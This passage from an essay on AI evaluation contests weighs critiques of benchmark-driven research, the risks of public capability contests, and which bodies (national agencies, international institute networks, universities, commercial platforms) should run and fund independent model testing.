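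Some critics doubt that safety suits this kind of scoring. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, point out that a photograph either contains a bird or doesn't, whereas people disagree about what it means for a system to be aligned with human values. A field that picks one measure too early may get very good at the wrong thing. This objection to a single "safety score" is sound, but it applies less to narrower questions with clear answers, such as whether the model revealed a password it had promised to keep secret.

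Lotfi and colleagues also argue that relying on benchmarks deprives ideas of support when their value appears only later. In the late 1990s, many researchers left neural networks for support vector machines, which did better on the tests of the time. They suggest judging papers by several standards at once, reserving funding and publication venues for work that no benchmark can yet measure, and choosing partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit.

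They concede that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost, and compare preserving ideas to protecting species before we know which ones we will need. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much a funder should spend. Research on neural networks survived years of poor results, so low scores don't always end work on a good idea. The proposals concern the distribution of research money more than the design of any one contest, and a funder could adopt them and still pay for regular evaluations.

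### Three objections to holding contests

Contests may speed up the development of the abilities they measure. History makes this plausible, since CASP probably helped attract DeepMind, and most of the Netflix Prize's gains came within a year. A new contest in programming or mathematics would probably add little to companies' existing commercial incentives. The concern is much stronger for abilities such as designing pathogens, where a public ranking could draw people to a goal that few were pursuing. Tests of those abilities should offer no prize, release no training data and perhaps report only whether a model exceeded a limit set in advance. Outside experts would learn less from the result, but that seems acceptable.

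Contests may also reward whoever has the most computing power, a complaint Lotfi and colleagues make about benchmarks generally. Limiting computing power would help, but, as in the ARC contest, it would also hide what programs can do with more. Organisers could therefore run two classes, one with a fixed budget to show whose methods are better and an open one to show what is possible for someone with money. Regulators should pay more attention to the open class, because an ability that costs $10,000 to use today may soon be much cheaper. Organisers should publish costs beside scores in both classes.

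The most serious worry is that a good result will give governments false confidence. Lotfi and colleagues warn that benchmarks are entering regulation, where a poor measure is far harder to replace than in research. South Korea has already faced a version of this problem in the rounds its government holds to choose which national AI models to support. The second round gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgments and 25 for users' judgments. 서 reports that one academic proposed using any outside index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30% of the total, arguing that public money would otherwise be spent on raising models' ranks on a foreign leaderboard.

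Governments can reduce the danger by giving each result an expiry date and requiring a new test when the model changes. The published result should also include the highest failure rate the test could not rule out. "No failures in 1,000 trials" sounds much safer than "up to 3 failures in every 1,000", though both describe the same evidence. A minister who wants to approve a model may still quote the first, and no contest design can prevent that. But without an independent test, the minister would have to rely on the company's own figures, which is probably worse.

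### Who should run the rounds

Governments already do some of this work. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a programme that will grade models on non-public data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, wrote the rules for DARPA's speech tests in 1988, so the agency has unusually long experience of overseeing such tests. In August the White House completed a separate voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration later declined to give key documents about that scheme to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

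Evaluators have good reasons to keep hacking tasks secret, but few to hide the rules of the evaluation. Outsiders can't judge a result without knowing which models the evaluators tested and what counted as a pass. South Korea's AI safety institute kept its evaluation results private from its launch in November 2024, and decided in 2026 to publish them gradually (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). A publication rule is more credible if an institute adopts it before seeing the results.

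Nine countries and the European Union also cooperate through a network founded in 2024 (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The network completed its first guide to good practice in 2026, and its members have held at least three joint tests. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part of that test (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

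These exercises are meant to improve testing methods, so they are closer to rehearsals than to contests. They are useful because two institutes that get different scores from the same model learn that their procedures differ. But the AI Security Institute's list of participants in the third test does not include the United States, which belongs to the network and is home to most of the leading companies. The network would need regular dates, hidden tasks and a commitment to publish before its tests could do for AI what CASP did for protein prediction.

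| Who runs the rounds | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One national government | Can protect secret tasks and, with new laws, compel companies to take part | May hide bad results or favour its own companies |
| A group of governments | Members can check one another's methods | Slow to agree, and any member can stay away |
| A university | Has good reason to publish its methods | Depends on companies' goodwill and short grants |
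| A commercial platform | Has the software and years of experience with cheating | Its owner may be an entrant |

Rivalry between the United States and China makes it harder to choose an evaluator, because neither is likely to let the other inspect its best models. South Korea hopes to serve as a neutral evaluator, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*. A third country would be more acceptable to both, but it would still need access to their models, which either could refuse. South Korea also may not be seen as neutral, because it has AI companies of its own.

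Behler and colleagues suggest that the winner of one challenge should organise the next and not compete in it. This spreads the work and would suit a contest among university groups. It would be a poor rule for frontier AI because it would exclude the model people most want to see tested and show one company the hidden tasks its rivals will face.

How an evaluation is funded matters as much as whether it is formally independent. CASP relied on a gift from one of its entrants. A frontier evaluation could avoid this by charging every large AI company a fixed fee, regardless of its results, and adding government money guaranteed for several rounds. A company could stop paying a voluntary fee after a bad score, so the fee would eventually have to be compulsory. Until then, governments should pay for at least the hidden tasks and the scoring, where a company's influence would do the most damage.
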